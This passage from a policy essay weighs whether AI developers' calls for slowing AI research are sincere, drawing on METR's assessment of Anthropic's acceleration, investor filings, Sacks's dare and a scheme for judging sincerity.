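The fourth study is the most relevant to AI companies. Its characters condemned an act and admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, participants were not as lenient toward characters who confessed to an unrelated wrong.

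The studies measured what people dislike, not whether it is wrong, and the offences were small. Few people would forgive a drunk driver because he had admitted to drinking. Still, the results suggest that a developer should admit to the conduct it wants limited. Amodei does this when he says that Anthropic speeds up the field. His admission that the company has "made many mistakes" is closer to a confession of unrelated faults, since he does not say there which mistakes he means.

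### Twice as fast

On 5 November, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, even as its chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The figure came from METR's assessment of the company.

METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking everything into account, METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a program can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

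This contradicts Amodei's appeal less than it seems to, because METR measured about a year of progress and only the last seven weeks of its visit came after his essay of 12 September. He had also given the acceleration as his first reason for wanting to slow down, so METR's findings largely confirmed his alarm. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Still, Anthropic chose to use its models to speed up AI development. It announced the 14-day wait eleven weeks after the essay, and until then it was urging other companies to accept a limit on speed that it had not tried itself.

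It is harder to establish whether Anthropic was going faster than competition required. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. If the field had sped up less than Anthropic, the company could not attribute all of its acceleration to keeping pace. But METR said the gap may instead exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A lab that was catching up would also have had to accelerate more than the field.

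The charge of misleading the public has more substance. METR read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one, which put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In Anthropic's defence, Brinsa notes that the company privately thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. However, readers needed to know how close the company was to a factor of two, because under Anthropic's own scaling policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause.

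Anthropic was franker with investors, stating in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing became public the same week as METR's assessment. By then Anthropic had nearly three more months of evidence than in August, which may explain some of the difference. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

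Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press. Its best defense is that it invited METR in, showed it the private report and let it publish its disagreement, which a company set on deceiving the public would be unlikely to do. The August wording was misleading in its emphasis, though perhaps not literally false.

### Fear and the share sale

Trent describes Anthropic's business as a loop in which the company releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous such models are, demands rules that only a few labs can afford, and calls the result prudence. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, describes other ways the leading companies could gain from a slowdown. It could prevent harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and a company whose models had stopped improving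 would have a respectable excuse for the lack of progress.

METR's findings count heavily against the idea that calls for restraint are an excuse for stalled progress, because a company hiding a plateau would not be improving at twice its old rate. The fear also seems real. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years. A company is unlikely to market its product by having senior scientists say it could kill everyone.

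A company can sincerely fear AI and still be insincere in asking for rules, because it might prefer no rule to one that made it lose the lead. The share sale that Karpf complained about does not contradict a call for rules, since the money can pay for safety research as well as chips. But it does add many owners with a reason to oppose any delay, which bears on whether the company wants the rules it asks for.

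Amodei replies that Anthropic has often made commercial sacrifices for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does, but says that at other times it doesn't, or events force its decision. The timing of the November measures is slight evidence in the company's favour. Parekh notes that the shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before. An executive who cared only about the share price might have thought it a bad time to announce a postponed model.

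### Sacks's dare

In September, David Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to show that they meant what they wrote. He told them that they themselves were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", as Constantin quotes him. In an interview, he described the industry as a duopoly of the two companies, according to 凤凰网.

The dare is a good reply to a developer that refuses precautions it could take alone without falling far behind. But daring a developer to stop completely is like daring one hockey player to wear a helmet in a league where nobody else does. He can refuse and still want a rule that everyone wear one. Sacks also underrated Google, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs. And if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with each other not to build something, they might need the antitrust permission that he had just refused them. They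 could each decide separately, but then neither would have any assurance that the other would hold back.

Sacks was asking others to act on a fear he did not share. He thought it was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). His request was not improper, since anyone may ask people to act on their own beliefs.

The companies partly accepted the challenge. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to work on safety, and Anthropic's measures of 30 November needed neither a law nor a waiver. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) scorned the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been a more accurate figure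 than 50.

For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the waits would total 84 days. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, they would total 12 to 18 months. A sincere developer in Schelling's position would do a little alone and accept far more if everybody had to. An insincere developer would do the same if it expected Congress to do nothing, so the difference between the two waits doesn't alone show whether a developer is sincere.

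### The other developers

OpenAI's position is consistent for the same reason as Anthropic's. There is decent evidence that OpenAI is sincere, because it paused training more than once and postponed its share sale. But it announced limited access for outside assessors without mentioning Altman's broader promise, so a reader could easily have concluded that it had kept that promise in full. OpenAI would also be badly placed to lecture others about runaway agents, though it has mostly avoided doing so.

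Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause is consistent with Google DeepMind continuing to compete. But the company has apparently not allowed embedded evaluators, a step that requires no agreement with other developers and is easier for Google than for its younger rivals. Until it publishes its terms for a pause, nobody can tell whether its willingness is sincere. The part of its record most relevant to whether it has misled the public is British parliamentarians' complaint that it published safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

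Musk's case is the weakest. He launched xAI soon after signing the 2023 letter, but he had called a pause unrealistic, so he can claim to be consistent in the same way as the hockey player. His support for SB 1047 deserves credit because it would have bound his own company. But in 2026 SpaceXAI does not appear to have matched Anthropic's evaluators or its delays, so there is little evidence that he would accept a limit now.

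### Telling a sincere call from a self-serving one

Suppose that half of the companies calling for rules are sincere. An essay in favour of rules is weak evidence of sincerity, because nearly any company would write one. If 95% of sincere companies and 85% of self-serving ones would do so, an essay raises the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to about 53%. Suppose also that legislators tighten a bill in ways the company dislikes, and that 90% of sincere companies but only 30% of self-serving ones would keep supporting it. A company that keeps supporting the bill is then 75% likely to be sincere, while one that turns against it is only 12.5% likely to be.

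The percentages are invented, but as with unilateral steps, the most telling conduct is whatever a pretender would find harder. Several kinds are visible from outside:

- The company keeps supporting a bill after other people have rewritten it. Anthropic's leaked draft counts against it here, since it was weaker than what Amodei had asked for in public.
- It tells investors the same things as lawmakers. A prospectus is useful evidence because American law makes a company liable for false statements in it. If a developer warned Congress of catastrophe but left the danger out of its filing, one of the two audiences would have reason to complain.
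- It lets an evaluator publish how fast it is improving compared with its rivals, so that outsiders can see whether it is going faster than it must.
- Its precautions grow with its stated alarm. If Amodei says next summer that the danger has doubled and the wait is still 14 days, people should notice.
- It announces in advance what it will do by itself if no law has passed by a certain date.
- It admits particular lapses before someone else discovers them.

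A frightening estimate of the chance of disaster does not belong on the list, because an advertiser has as much reason to give one as a worried scientist does.

### When a hypocrite is right

In 1784, Thomas Jefferson proposed that Congress ban slavery in the western territories from 1800. The ban failed by a single vote. Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people during his life, so he was a hypocrite, but that would have been an absurd reason to vote against the ban.

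A speed limit on AI research would do the same good or harm even if a cynic had drafted it. Lawmakers who suspect Anthropic's motives should look in the text for provisions that might give the company an advantage, remove them, and judge what is left. This is quicker than trying to work out what Amodei wants, and it works even if his motives are mixed.

Motives do matter where the public has to take a company's word. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's unreleased models or the evidence the company had METR leave out. If the case for a rule rests on facts only the companies know, a record of misleading statements is a reason to doubt their claims, and therefore to give evaluators a legal right to check them.

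The charge of hypocrisy also applies only to companies that call for rules. Zuckerberg mostly avoids it because he never called for a coordinated slowdown. If critics punish only the developers that speak up, executives will learn to stay silent, and the race will continue with fewer objections.
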